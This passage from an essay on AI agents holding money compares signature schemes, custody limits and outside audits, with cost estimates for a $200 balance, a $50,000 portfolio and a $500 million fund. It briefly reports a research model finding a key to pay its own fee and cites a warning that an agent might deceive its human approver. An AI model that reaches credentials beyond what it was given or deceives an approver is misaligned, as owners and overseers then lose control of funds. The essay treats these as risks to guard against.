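Marino and Juels are more flexible and suggest that researchers look at wallets that require a second signature from a human or a "more-trusted" agent. Using an agent as the second signer could work for a user's own wallet, especially if that agent runs on a different model and gets its own information. At a firm, an agent is a bad substitute for a second person. The second signature is meant to stop one employee from acting alone, and an employee who can change the agent's instructions controls both signatures.

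An agent could more safely provide a required third signature on each transfer. Two people would still have to approve the transfer, and the agent could block it but not replace either of them. The agent might notice that the recipient's address differs by one character from the usual one, which a tired person would miss. But false alarms would hold up legitimate payments, and a broken agent could block every transfer until someone replaced it.

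Human signers have limited time, and checking 200 transfers at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes. A firm that wants its second signer to check each transfer properly has to keep the number of transfers they must review small, for example by sending routine payments only to recipients approved in advance.

### No custody, limited custody or outside checks

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, come closest to arguing that agents should hold no assets. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they warn that an agent connected to a bank account "would be in a position to drain" it. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh those risks.

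Their conclusion, though, is about autonomy, not custody. They call an agent "fully autonomous" if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent that can only use a payment tool supplied by its developers doesn't meet this definition, so a ban on fully autonomous agents would still allow it, even if the tool can empty the account.

But Marino and Juels's concern about code does bear on custody. They point out that an agent might learn to use crypto without anyone giving it a wallet. OpenAI's research model did roughly this when it found a key it could use to pay its fee. Keeping assets away from an agent therefore also means controlling what code it can run and which credentials it can reach.

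Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own. Wallets like OwlTing's show that this restraint didn't last.

Most of the people who build or study these systems prefer limits. Marino and Juels want researchers to investigate caps on funding and spending, reversible transactions, and proof of human approval for unusual payments, but they don't ask for a ban. They also warn that an agent might try to deceive the person giving the approval. Philips and OwlTing would let an agent pay within limits a person sets. South and colleagues would too, but in their ticket example the agent has permission to spend money that another company holds. This is better than giving the agent its own wallet, because the company can refuse a payment and doesn't depend on the agent to keep a key safe.

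UK policy seems to be moving towards limits as well. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) describes an FCA review of AI in which the most independent agents manage recurring payments within agreed limits while the customer monitors the results. GoCardless, which sells payment services and has an interest in this future, also reports the review's finding that current payment rules assume a human approves each transaction. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments from a wallet that an agent controls, and what they might be liable for if they do. It has not endorsed such wallets in general.

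The third approach would let the manager hold the assets and have outsiders check them. The SEC (2026) proposed this for advisers' crypto, saying that it would expand investors' choice. A&O Shearman notes that the proposal would also make advisers disclose self-custody on their public forms. The proposal was written for human advisers and would not be easy to extend to agents, because a yearly check by an accountant can show whether an adviser is honest, but an agent that passes may be running on a different model a few months later.

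### Three sums of money

The right approach depends heavily on the amount managed. For the two smaller sums, the table uses $3,500, the lowest cost GAO found for a surprise examination. For the fund, it uses the SEC's 2009 estimates of $125,000 for an examination and $250,000 for an internal control report.

| | $200 shopping balance | $50,000 personal portfolio | $500 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|
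| No custody | A card company holds the money and the user approves each purchase | A broker holds the assets and the agent can only trade | An independent custodian holds the assets and the agent can only trade |
| Custody up to a limit | The agent can lose $200 | The agent can lose a small payment balance, such as $500 | A limit of 1 percent is still $5 million |
| Custody with outside checks | An examination costs 17.5 times the balance | An examination costs 7 percent of the portfolio | The examination and report cost 0.075 percent of the fund a year |

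A limit is enough for the $200 shopping balance. Requiring approval for every purchase would defeat the purpose of delegating the shopping, and paying an accountant would make no sense for so small a sum. The user should avoid automatic refills, since an agent that loses $200 every week will lose $10,400 in a year.

Giving an AI agent a credit card with a $200 limit is probably better than giving it a crypto wallet with $200 in it. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that US law typically limits a customer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card. With a debit card, the user could therefore lose the whole $200.

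It isn't clear how far these limits cover an agent's mistakes, because the user did authorise the agent to shop. South and colleagues note that the law of agency can bind people to what a human agent appeared to have permission to do, and that nobody yet knows how courts will apply this to AI. According to GoCardless, the UK government plans to consult on who should be liable.

For the $50,000 portfolio, the agent should trade through a broker and be unable to withdraw money. Brokers hold customers' assets anyway, so this costs little or nothing extra, whereas a yearly examination would cost more than many portfolios earn. The owner should also limit what the agent can buy, since a ban on withdrawals doesn't prevent bad trades. If the agent needs to pay for data or other services, it can have a separate balance of a few hundred dollars.

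Some owners will want tokens that no broker supports. They can keep the key themselves and sign each trade. The law should probably let them give the agent the key instead, but doing so is a bad idea with savings they can't afford to lose.

The $500 million fund should have an independent custodian, and its agent should not be able to send money to outsiders. The fund can easily afford this. Its investors didn't choose the agent and can't supervise it, and any useful spending limit would be large enough to attract thieves. The fund should also pay for outside checks, because the custodian may be using AI agents of its own. The auditor should get records directly from DTC and find out whether the manager and custodian rely on the same model.

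The hardest case for the fund is a new token that no custodian will hold. Under the two-person condition, the agent could only recommend a transfer, and the fund might miss some trades while waiting for approval. If the fund's strategy depends on moving such tokens within seconds, it should leave them out of the portfolio until a custodian will take them.
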